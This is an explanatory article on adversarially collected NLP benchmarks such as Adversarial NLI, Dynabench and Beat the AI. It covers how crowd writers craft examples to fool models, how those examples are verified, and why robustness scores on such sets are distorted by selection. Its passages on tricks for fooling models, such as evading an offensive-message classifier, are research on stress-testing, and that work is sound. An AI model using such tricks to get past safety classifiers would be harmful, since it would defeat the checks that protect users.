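# Adversarially collected benchmarks and the validity of their robustness scores

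## What is adversarial data collection, and what was it meant to fix?

Adversarial data collection is a way of building machine learning datasets in which people write examples for a trained model to answer and try to make it fail. Other people then check that the intended answers are correct. The model under attack is called the adversary model. Researchers usually add the new examples to the training data, retrain the model and let people attack the new version. Each such cycle is called a round. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known dataset of this kind, and *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public web platform for making more of them.

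Researchers also use such datasets as benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a set of examples with known answers and a scoring rule. A robustness score is a model's accuracy on examples chosen to be hard or to differ from the training data.

### Some basic terms

Much of this work uses one task, natural language inference (NLI). A model reads a text, the premise, and a second statement, the hypothesis. It then decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave crowd workers photo captions as premises and asked for one hypothesis of each kind. Their instructions offered these for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

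- entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral (left open): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The workers produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs in three parts. Models learn from the training set (550,152 pairs). Researchers use the development set (10,000 pairs) to choose among models or settings, and should use the test set (another 10,000) only to report the final score. They keep these two sets out of training because a model can do much better on pairs it has learned from than on new ones. One of the first classifiers that Bowman and colleagues ran on SNLI got 99.7% of the training pairs right but only 78.2% of the test pairs.

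Since about 2018, most language models have learned in two stages. A model such as BERT, which Google released that year, first learns from large amounts of plain text. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on labelled examples of one task. During training, software saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. A single run can therefore produce several slightly different models, and researchers have to choose which one to report.

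Fine-tuning also involves chance. The random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, determines the initial values of any newly added parameters and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with texts from several genres, and varied only those two things. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set. On pairs that swap subject and object, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Those pairs belong to the most variable category in the test, and accuracy varied much less in most of the others. Still, runs with nearly identical scores on ordinary data can differ widely on hard data. Seeds can also matter on ordinary tasks, especially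 small ones. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 across five seeds on COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, which is a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

### Saturated benchmarks and accidental cues

Two complaints about existing benchmarks prompted the method. One was that models reached human scores on them too quickly. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks with a single averaged score, appeared in 2018. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured a human average of 87.1 and reported that the best system's average had risen from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019. By early July the best system scored 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder replacement. By comparison, Nie and colleagues estimated that models took about 15 years to approach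 human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it has little room left to show progress. Models can still have obvious weaknesses at that point, as they did when GLUE's average score became saturated. In Nangia and Bowman's study, the best system beat people on only four of GLUE's nine tasks, although those people were not experts and had short instructions and 20 examples per task. On GLUE's diagnostic set for entailment, models reached a correlation of 0.42 with the correct labels, compared with 0.80 for people.

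The other complaint was about what the scores measured. A crowd worker who has to contradict a caption quickly can add "not" or "nobody", or say that the person in the photo is asleep. A neutral hypothesis is easy to write by adding a purpose or a reason, and an entailed one by replacing "dog" with "animal". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how well such habits predict the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing the most common label. It got 67.0% on SNLI, where guessing gives 34.3%, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets, where guessing gives about 35%.

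The instructions may have partly caused these patterns. The sample answers about the two dogs contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and all three were typical of their labels in the finished data. The word "cat" was associated with the contradiction label, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

A cue in the data does not prove that better models rely on it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and the pairs it got wrong. The best of three leading NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, for 86.5% overall. The overall score clearly overstated the model's ability, although pairs without an obvious cue may also be harder for other reasons, which could explain some of the gap. The model was doing more than spotting negations, since 72.7% is far above chance.

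*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) shows that such cues persist in data written by language models. *SEA-NLI* (2026) ran a hypothesis-only check on its dataset about Southeast Asian cultures before relying on it. Without the premise, models scored between 21 and 29, below the 33.3 that the paper took as chance level.

Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing easy examples from a dataset may not be enough, because it can create new cues. If one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn that pattern instead. One of their suggestions was to have a model flag overused patterns while people are still writing. Adversarial data collection goes further by rewarding writers for examples that the model gets wrong. Writers who can no longer fool the model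 with "nobody" have to try something else, and the benchmark can be updated by starting another round against a newer model. Nie and colleagues gave both reasons for building their benchmark.

### Three practices that the word "adversarial" tends to blur

Adversarial data collection is distinctive because a writer sees the model's answer and changes the example in response. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Quizbowl, a trivia contest in which players may interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. A writer begins a question about Brahms with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The system answers correctly at once, and the writer notices that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms. The writer rewrites the clue to describe Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system now guesses Chopin.

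Adversarial filtering needs no such writer. It starts from an existing pool of examples and removes those that an adversary model gets right. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the procedure for a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video. The true ending came from the video's next caption, and a language model wrote 1,023 false endings for each context. The researchers then repeated these steps:

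1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Train classifiers on one part to tell true endings from false ones by style alone.
3. Run them on the other part, and replace false endings that they see through with ones that deceive them.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from around 60% to nearly chance. People then removed gibberish and false endings that made too much sense. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the models of the time scored below 60%. *HellaSwag* (2019) applies the same procedure to build a harder dataset, and stresses that the examples stay difficult no matter how one divides them into training and test data.

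To build a challenge set, specialists write examples that test a suspected weakness in models. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) tests English-to-French translation with 108 short sentences, each built around one difference between the languages. "John misses Mary" has to become "Mary manque à John", with the two names changing places. In NLI, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. It uses 30 sentence templates, written around this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, to generate 1,000 examples each. In one example, the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". Four models that did well on MultiNLI mostly scored under 10% on examples where the shortcut gives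 the wrong answer, while random guessing would score 50%. The subject-object swaps in the experiment with 100 copies of BERT come from this set, known as HANS.

The sentences in HANS were chosen without reference to any model's errors. The distinction between challenge sets and adversarial data is not perfectly sharp, since Isabelle and colleagues admit that they chose some sentences because they knew where older translation systems were weak. But a challenge set comes with a statement of what it tests, which readers can judge without knowing about any adversary model. The contents of an adversarially collected or filtered test depend partly on which model was used to collect or filter it.

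### Where the method came from

Adversarial data collection is older than the NLI benchmarks. In 2011 Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, paid crowd workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. Workers immediately saw the classifier's label for each page they submitted, and trusted judges checked the submissions. The bonus, up to 50 cents, was larger when the classifier was more confident in a wrong label. A hate-speech classifier got 27% of the submitted pages wrong, compared with 9% when people checked pages sampled evenly across its confidence levels.

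*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) described a shared task called "Build It Break It". The name, which remained in use for a while, came from a contest in secure programming. Teams of builders made language systems, and teams of breakers tried to make them fail. A breaker took a sentence such as "I love this movie!" and altered it, say to "I'm mad for this movie!". The pair broke a system if the system got one version right and the other wrong. Each of the six sentiment systems broke on roughly a quarter of the pairs. Breakers had seen the systems' predictions on some development data, but the task was not yet adversarial data collection in the full sense, because they could not test a sentence on the systems and see the result, and nobody retrained the systems afterwards. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable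 and recommended an outside check in future.

The repeated rounds came from *Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). Workers taught a virtual dragon to follow written commands, and the interface told them when the current model already handled an example. The bonus went to the workers whose examples trained the best models, so they gained nothing by writing commands too difficult for a model to learn from.

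Wallace and colleagues then had 115 writers produce 1,213 questions while seeing a live model's guesses and the words that most influenced those guesses. A question the model got wrong might simply be a bad question, so the researchers also checked that the questions were fair to people by reading 60 of them to human players alongside 60 ordinary ones. The players correctly answered 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

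*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied the whole cycle to offensive messages. Crowd workers wrote offensive messages that a classifier would label safe, the researchers retrained the classifier on them, and the workers attacked again, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no model to beat, as a comparison. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of those, but in only 2.6% of the first adversarial round and 1.2% of the third, while the share of messages with the word "not" rose from 2.8% to 9.8% by the third round. Having to fool a classifier made workers rely less on profanity, as intended, but it also made their messages less like the ones people write without a model to beat. Whether that is a benefit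 or a drawback depends on what the data are for.

### Training, diagnosis and measurement

People use adversarially collected examples to train better models, to find where a model fails, and to measure how good models are. Each use needs different evidence. A handful of verified errors is enough to show that a model has a weakness. The examples are useful for training if the retrained model does better, including on data that wasn't collected adversarially. Measurement has the strictest requirements, because a score is informative only if we know what the examples represent.

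The early web-page study shows how much these can differ. It succeeded as diagnosis, and the classifier had made many of the errors with full confidence. Yet Attenberg and colleagues cautioned that training a model on too many of its worst mistakes can be disastrous for learning, much as a few extreme points can drag a regression line away from the rest of the data. They added that some training methods benefit greatly from extra weight on errors, so the question was open. The 27% figure is the success rate of people who were looking for errors, so it does not estimate how often the classifier erred on the web at large.

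Kiela and colleagues accept that adversarial examples do not represent the average case, but argue that the worst case matters more for systems that people will depend on. That is a good reason to look for failures, but a score on those failures does not predict ordinary performance. Measuring ordinary performance still requires randomly chosen text, as Isabelle and colleagues said of their own challenge set. By 2022, researchers openly disagreed about how to use adversarial data collection. The preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) recommends it for both evaluating and training models. In the abstract of his invited talk at the same workshop, Samuel Bowman endorses it for training and for finding failures but rejects it for building fixed benchmarks.

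A robustness score from such a benchmark depends on how both the examples and the model checkpoint were selected. Examples are included because a particular adversary model got them wrong, or because someone was trying to make it do so. The checkpoint is chosen because it scored well on some held-out set, and the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the winning model's true performance, an effect known as the winner's curse. The two selections can also interact. For their second round, Nie and colleagues chose the training settings whose model scored best on the first round's development set, which consisted entirely of another model's mistakes. They then trained several new models with those settings and different random seeds, and the writer faced a randomly picked one at each turn.

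## How is such a benchmark built, round by round?

Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI in three rounds, each against a stronger model, using nearly the same procedure each time. They call the procedure HAMLET (Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training). The writers were crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

### One example from start to finish

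At the start of a job, the writer receives a target label and a context, which is this dataset's name for the premise. In one job from round 2, the context was a Wikipedia passage that defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat and contrasts them with ranged weapons, "which act at a distance". The target label was contradiction. The interface replaces that technical term with a request for a statement that is "definitely incorrect" given the context. It describes an entailed statement as "definitely correct" and a neutral one as neither.

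The writer entered "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The adversary model labels each hypothesis as soon as the writer submits it, and the screen shows the model's probability for each label. Here the model predicted entailment instead of the target label, contradiction, so the writer had fooled it and could stop. If it had predicted contradiction, the writer would have used the probabilities to guide another try with the same context and label. Writers had at most five tries per context in round 1 and ten in the later rounds.

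Writers who fool the model also explain why they think it went wrong. One wrote that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat, "but NOT ranged".

The model's label now differs from the writer's, and either could be wrong, so two other workers, the verifiers, judge the pair. Here, one chose contradiction and the other chose neutral, which is defensible because the passage never states outright that a melee weapon is no good at a distance. A third verifier broke the tie by choosing contradiction, and the pair went into the development set for round 2.

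Nie and colleagues paid writers a standard rate, plus a bonus for each model error that the verifiers confirmed. If confirmation had not been required, a writer could have earned the bonus by entering a true statement and calling it false.

### Where the examples go

What happens to a pair depends on the model's answer and the verifiers' votes:

- If the model was right, the pair goes into the training set, and nobody checks its label.
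- If the model was wrong and two verifiers sided with the writer, the pair can go into the training, development or test set.
- If two verifiers agreed with each other and overruled the writer, the pair goes into the training set only.
- If the verifiers could not agree, the researchers discard the pair.

The development and test sets therefore contain only verified errors. The published rates imply that about 85% of the training examples are pairs that the adversary model got right, and only about 6% are verified errors. A model fine-tuned on the training set is thus tested on a very different selection of examples from the one it was trained on, even though both came from the same jobs.

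The labels are also more balanced in the test set than in the training set. Each label accounts for about a third of the test pairs, but 42% of the training pairs are neutral and only 26% are contradictions.

Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers for the test set. None of these writers' examples appear in the training data, so a model cannot do well on them by learning the writers' habits of phrasing. They call the difference between this part of the test set and the whole negligible, but their figures show a small effect. A BERT model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 19.8% on the whole test set and 19.9% on the reserved writers' examples. Adding all three rounds and a fact-checking dataset called FEVER to its training data raised those scores to 49.3% and 44.2%. The same additions raised the scores of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT from 2019, from 31.1% to 53.7% on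 the whole test set and from 31.4% to 49.7% on the reserved writers' examples. For both models, the gap opened only after training on the other writers' work. The models probably learned some of those writers' habits, but about four fifths of the improvement carried over to the reserved writers' examples.

### The three rounds in numbers

Each round had its own adversary and its own contexts. The adversary in round 1 was a single BERT-Large model, the best the researchers could train on SNLI and MultiNLI. For round 2, they switched to RoBERTa and added FEVER and the round 1 training data to the training set. For round 3, they also added the round 2 training data. Both of these later rounds switched at random among several models, which made it harder for writers to exploit the quirks of any one model.

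| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | one BERT-Large model | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models |
| Contexts | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 | 1,000 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Development and test examples | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each | 200 each |
| Error rate before verification | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
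| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Tries per context, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per verified error, mean (median) | 199.2 (125.2) | 355.3 (189.1) | 284.0 (157.0) | 337.3 (189.6) |

The error rate before verification counts every pair on which the model disagreed with the writer, while the verified error rate counts only those where other people confirmed the writer's label. In round 1, 38% of the apparent errors failed this check, and in rounds 2 and 3 about half did. Without verification, the reported error rates for the later models would have been about twice as high.

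The verified error rate fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 2. Nie and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign of a better model, provided that the writers are equally good and the contexts equally difficult. Both rounds used Wikipedia passages as contexts (250 to 600 characters long in round 1), but other conditions changed. In round 2, a writer could submit ten failed hypotheses for a passage instead of five, and each failure lowers the error rate. The random switching between models also made the task harder. The drop is so large that the better model probably explains much of it, but the table cannot show how much.

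Round 3 is even harder to compare with the others because the researchers deliberately varied the texts, adding contexts from news, fiction, court and presidential debate transcripts, and WikiHow instructions, along with longer passages from an older entailment dataset. The verified error rate rose slightly, from 8.07% to 8.60%, although the model had more training data than before. On the Wikipedia contexts alone, it fell to 6.92%. The small overall rise is therefore weak evidence about whether the model had got better or worse, and the Wikipedia rate is the fairer comparison with round 2.

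According to the paper, both the number of tries and the time per verified error go up in later rounds. On Wikipedia contexts, the mean number of tries did rise from 6.4 in round 2 to 7.4 in round 3, but the mean time fell from 355 to 337 seconds and the median barely changed. The writers might have learned to work faster with practice.

The new texts also changed what people wrote about. Wikipedia articles tend to give dates in their first line, and writers used them. Given a passage about a 2004 remake of a 1978 horror film with the same title, a writer in round 2 wrote "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The target label was entailment, which was correct in 2019, when the hypothesis was written. In the development sets, 30% of the hypotheses from round 1 and 27% of those from round 2 contain numbers, compared with 15% in round 3. A typical example from the news contexts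 relies on everyday knowledge instead. A news report describes a motorcyclist who collided with a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." The model labeled this neutral, but both verifiers agreed with the writer that it was entailment.

A model's scores on the three test sets can therefore differ because of the subject matter as well as the strength of the adversary. Passage length also complicates comparisons with SNLI. Nie and colleagues chose passages much longer than SNLI's photo captions, partly because they expected longer texts to yield harder examples, so some of the dataset's difficulty would exist even without an adversary.

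Checking and retrying add to the cost of each example. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of creating and validating an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.64 for a validated example in MultiNLI and $0.50 in SNLI. They expect costs to rise with each round, since better models take more attempts to fool, but argue that the benchmark could still be good value if it lasts longer.

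### "Beat the AI": three adversaries with the same training data

The type of model and its training data both changed between rounds 1 and 2 of Adversarial NLI, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a stronger adversary. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept the training data fixed in *Beat the AI* and varied only the model. They collected three datasets, each against a different adversary, and did not retrain any adversary on the writers' examples.

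The task was reading comprehension. All three adversary models were trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The weakest was BiDAF, which predates BERT, and the others were BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. On SQuAD's validation questions, they scored 77.5%, 90.3% and 93.6% respectively on F1, a measure of word overlap.

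The writer reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model then picks out its own answer, and software compares the two. In NLI this comparison is trivial, because there are only three labels. Here the two answers can differ by a word or two and both be acceptable, so the researchers used F1 to decide whether the model had won:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the writer's answer, and R is the share of words in the writer's answer that also appear in the model's. If the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", P is 2/3, R is 1, and F1 is 80%. Any F1 above 40% counted as a win for the model, and the writer had to try again.

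Writers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. The order matches the models' scores on SQuAD, though the step from BERT to RoBERTa is small. The time writers spent does not follow this order exactly. A paid job asked for up to five successful questions and took an average of 9.2 minutes against BiDAF, 12.0 against BERT and 11.4 against RoBERTa.

These success rates aren't directly comparable with the much lower error rates in Adversarial NLI, because they count a writer's wins before other people have checked the questions. The writers could also ask anything that the passage answers, whereas an NLI writer has to produce a hypothesis with an assigned label. And a model that has to find the right words in a paragraph can go wrong in many more ways than one that picks from three labels.

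Each dataset has 10,000 training questions, 1,000 validation questions and 1,000 test questions. The adversary model failed on every question, including the training questions, so Bartolo and colleagues did not keep the easy examples that make up most of Adversarial NLI's training set. Their check on the questions was more lenient than Adversarial NLI's, which required two verifiers to agree with the writer. Here a question passed if at least one of three other people gave an answer that matched the writer's. The pass rate was 88.0% for questions written against BiDAF, 85.4% for BERT and 82.6% for RoBERTa, and people's scores on the finished questions fell in the same order. The researchers removed the questions that failed this check from the validation and test sets. They did not run it on the training questions, but they reviewed samples of each worker's questions by hand and threw out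 all the work of anyone whose success rate fell below 80%. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

Questions in the new datasets share fewer consecutive words with their passages than SQuAD questions do. The longest shared run averages 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF dataset, 2.1 in the BERT dataset and 2.0 in the RoBERTa dataset. Some of the drop from 3.0 to 2.2 may come from the interface's instruction to avoid words from the paragraph, rather than from writing against a model that is good at matching words. The small differences among the three adversarial datasets are better evidence of the model's effect.

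### What Dynabench added

Facebook launched Dynabench in September 2020 with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Anyone with a browser could write examples or check other people's, and researchers could connect paid crowd workers to the same system. Writers could see the model's probabilities and which words had most influenced its answer.

Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) describes a process with no fixed number of rounds. The people in charge of a task choose one or more strong models as targets, and the platform collects examples against them and periodically releases updated datasets. Once newer models correctly handle most or all of the examples that fooled the old ones, they can become the targets of a new round. Meta AI wrote that this process "cannot saturate", but the fixed set of examples from any one round can still saturate,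 so the claim holds only as long as someone keeps funding new rounds.

The methods differed across the four tasks. For NLI, Kiela and colleagues began a fourth round after the three in Adversarial NLI. They had writers try to fool two models with different architectures, so that the new examples would depend less on the weaknesses of one design. For question answering, they used the three "Beat the AI" datasets as the first round, then had writers try to fool a RoBERTa model trained on them.

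For the sentiment task, the organisers had some workers write sentences from scratch and others edit a sentence from a real product or service review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences were more varied. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers, and ran four rounds. For about half of the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also changed the text just enough to reverse its correct label. These pairs help locate a model's boundary between labels more precisely, and they reduce the risk that the model merely learns the style of a small group of writers.

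Kiela and colleagues report verified error rates of 33.24% for NLI, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for sentiment and 43.90% for hate speech. They warn against comparing these rates across tasks because the interfaces and models differ too much. The NLI rate probably describes only the fourth round, although it is listed with a total of 170,294 examples over four rounds. The three rounds of Adversarial NLI account for 169,265 of those examples and have a verified error rate of 9.52%, so the remaining 1,029 could not have raised the overall rate to 33%.

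Dynabench's designers hoped to attract expert linguists, whom they expected to fool models much more often than crowd workers did. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), all with postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, describe writing 100 questions on the platform against a strong question-answering model. The platform counted 45 as successes. Each success took about 26 minutes when one of them worked alone, and about 46 minutes of combined working time in sessions with two people.

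They found 10 more questions that had fooled the model without the platform detecting it, mainly because of the 40% rule, which Dynabench had adopted from "Beat the AI". One question asked what a film producer was working on. The correct answer was a sequel to "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model gave the title of the original film. The two answers share so many words that the platform scored the model as correct. The writers also learned to exploit the model's tendency to give short answers, for instance by asking for the "full location" of a story. They thought that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real situations. The figures are anecdotal, since they come from only three writers and 100 questions, but they show how the scoring rule can influence which examples enter a dataset.

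### Dynabench since 2021

In September 2021, Facebook AI (2021) began letting outside researchers set up their own tasks on the platform. The company later handed it to MLCommons, the engineering consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks for computer hardware. By then, more than 1,800 people had registered, and the community had contributed over 500,000 examples.

Under its new owner, Dynabench became a more general host for competitions. One was DataPerf, a series of challenges about the quality of datasets and of the algorithms for working with them. MLCommons eventually combined Dynabench and DataPerf in a single working group. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on limited text, also used the site for a leaderboard, which didn't require anyone to write examples against a model. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers wanted the leaderboard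 to stay open after the contest ended.

The page for MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* working group still presents Dynabench as the group's platform and describes adversarial collection as a new approach to benchmarking. The group's objectives include a sustainable funding model and a plan for managing Dynabench as a product. Both suggest that the platform's future is not secure. Searches for it may also turn up a different DynaBench, the dataset in *DynaGuard* (2025), which is about whether a chatbot's replies comply with a given set of policies.

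The term "dynamic benchmark" has broadened. *DeepFact* (2026) still names Adversarial NLI and Dynabench as the templates for one type, in which people keep adding examples that expose a model's weaknesses. Other types change because the world changes, or because their makers keep drawing new questions from real conversations with users. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) discusses the category mainly through benchmarks such as LiveBench, which takes new questions from recent news and research papers. The purpose is to keep the questions out of the models' training data, and a question can qualify whether or not any model fails it. Cost is one reason for the shift. *YourBench* (2025) calls the Dynabench approach "expensive and slow to scale" and uses language models to generate the questions instead.

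People still write questions to defeat models. In late 2026, Google invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong (*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*).

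## Why does the model that was in the loop score so low?

The BERT-Large model that served as the adversary in round 1 of Adversarial NLI scores 0.0% on that round's test set, where random guessing would score 33%. Yet its verified error rate in that round was only 18.33%. It scores zero because Nie and colleagues included only examples it had gotten wrong, and it makes the same mistakes when run on them again. A model that failed once in a thousand attempts would also score zero on a test set made up of its failures.

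The score of zero does not measure how often the model fails. To learn how hard the examples are, we need the score of an equally good model that was not in the loop.

### What an equally good model would score

Suppose researchers train a twin of the adversary, using the same data and settings but a different random seed. For each item in a pool of candidate examples, let p be the chance that a model from a fresh training run gets the item right. The average of p over the pool, E[p], is the expected accuracy of both the adversary and its twin on the whole pool.

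Now keep only the items that the adversary gets wrong. The twin's expected score on them takes three steps to work out:

1. The adversary gets an item wrong with probability 1 − p, so the share of the pool that survives is E[1 − p] on average.
2. The two training runs are independent, so the chance that the adversary gets an item wrong and the twin gets it right is p(1 − p). Over the whole pool, the share of such items is E[p(1 − p)].
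3. Dividing the second share by the first gives the twin's accuracy on the surviving items, as long as the pool is large:

twin's accuracy = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, every run gets the same 800 right and the same 100 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 100 right.

| Items in the pool | p | Items the adversary gets wrong | Of those, items the twin gets right |
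|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 in total | | 150 | 25 |

Both models score 85% on the pool, and neither is better than the other. The test set keeps only the 150 or so items that the adversary got wrong, so the adversary scores 0% on it, while the twin scores about 17%. The gap comes from about 50 items that either model could have got right or wrong, and that the adversary happened to get wrong. Selecting items by a model's failures therefore understates that model's accuracy, which is the winner's curse in reverse.

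The twin's score depends on how p varies from item to item. If every item had a p of 0.85, errors would be random and the twin would score 85% on the items the adversary got wrong. If every p were either 0 or 1, all runs would fail on the same items and the twin would also score zero. A twin's score on a real dataset therefore roughly measures how much the selection of items depended on chance.

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) estimated p for real data. They trained 50 BERT models of each size and counted how many of the 50 got each pair in a MultiNLI development set right. For most pairs, either all 50 models were right or none were, but a sizable fraction fell in between. Two BERT-Large models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers on 8.6% of the pairs, although the standard deviation of overall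 accuracy was only 0.2 points.

These figures allow a rough estimate of a twin's score on the pairs the adversary got wrong. If a run gets a pair right with probability p, then one of two runs is right and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), so E[p(1 − p)] is half the rate of such splits. Here E[p(1 − p)] is at most 4.3%, because the disagreement rate also includes pairs where both models are wrong but give different answers. If the adversary got 15% of the pairs wrong, a twin would score up to 4.3/15, or about 29%, on those pairs.

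The formula assumes that nobody tailored the pool to the adversary. That holds for adversarial filtering, but human writers may exploit a quirk of one run, and a twin without the quirk would then do better than the formula predicts.

### Retraining the adversaries of "Beat the AI"

Bartolo and colleagues tested this by training each of their three adversaries ten more times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random seed, and running the new models on the questions that had beaten the original. They report F1 and exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the question writer's.

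| Adversary, on its own dataset | Exact match, original (dev / test) | Exact match, retrained (dev / test) | F1, original (dev / test) | F1, retrained (dev / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.7 / 11.6 | 5.3 / 5.5 | 20.4 / 21.3 |
| BERT | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.7 / 18.9 | 4.9 / 5.3 | 30.1 / 29.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 / 0.0 | 15.7 / 16.1 | 6.1 / 5.9 | 25.8 / 26.7 |

The retrained scores are averages over the ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.2 points. A score of zero is far outside the normal variation between runs, so selection must have produced it.

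The original models have an F1 above zero because an answer that overlapped slightly with the writer's still counted as wrong. Exact match understates how well the retrained models did, because an answer one word too long would have counted as correct during collection but scores zero on this metric.

Luck explains only part of the gap, though. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the original BERT had an exact match of 82.7% and the original RoBERTa 86.9%. On the adversarial questions, retraining raised their scores from zero to less than 20%, so the retrained models still failed most of the questions that the originals had failed.

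BERT's share is uncertain by a few points, because elsewhere in the paper BERT models trained on SQuAD average 24.4% on the same test questions, instead of 18.9%. A second case is less reliable. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports an exact match of 0.0 for the BERT model in the loop and 8.4 for one retrained on half the data, but that row has identical figures for BERT and another model, ELECTRA, on the new test sets, which may be a copying error.

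Bartolo and colleagues treat the retrained models' scores as a baseline. A new BERT model that gets 19% on questions written against BERT has therefore gained nothing over the old one. They also suggest using several adversaries in future, so that a dataset depends less on a single training run.

### Why several adversaries together score above zero

Nie and colleagues used several models in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. These models score 19.3% on the round 2 test set and 20.4% on the round 3 test set. A randomly picked model answered at each turn, so a pair could enter the dataset after just one model got it wrong. The others were not tested on it, and some would have answered correctly.

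If the set has k equally good models, each of them faced about 1/k of the pairs that ended up in the test set. It scores zero on those and does as well as any twin on the rest:

average score of the set = (1 − 1/k) × twin's accuracy

With five models, an average of 19.3% would correspond to about 24% for a twin outside the set, and with only two, to about 39%.

Nie and colleagues point out that both scores are well below chance, and conclude that writers had found weaknesses of the whole model class rather than one model's quirks. The number of models matters for this argument, because a twin's 39% would be above chance. But other results in the paper support their conclusion. Three RoBERTa set-ups with less training data, none of which any round 3 writer had faced, score between 22.0% and 22.4% on the round 3 test set, only about two points above the 20.4% scored by the models in the loop.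 This suggests that most of what made these pairs hard for RoBERTa was not specific to those models.

### Errors that a model family shares

BERT does better than RoBERTa on those same round 3 pairs, even though it is weaker on ordinary data such as MultiNLI, where it scores about 86% to RoBERTa's 91%. After training on SNLI, MultiNLI and the first two rounds, BERT scores 33.4% on the round 3 pairs. The RoBERTa adversaries, trained on the same data plus FEVER, score 13 points lower.

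BERT's 33.4% is no better than guessing, so it isn't evidence that BERT understood the pairs. RoBERTa does worse than guessing because the round 3 pairs were selected to mislead it. BERT tends to make different mistakes, which the writers had no reason to look for.

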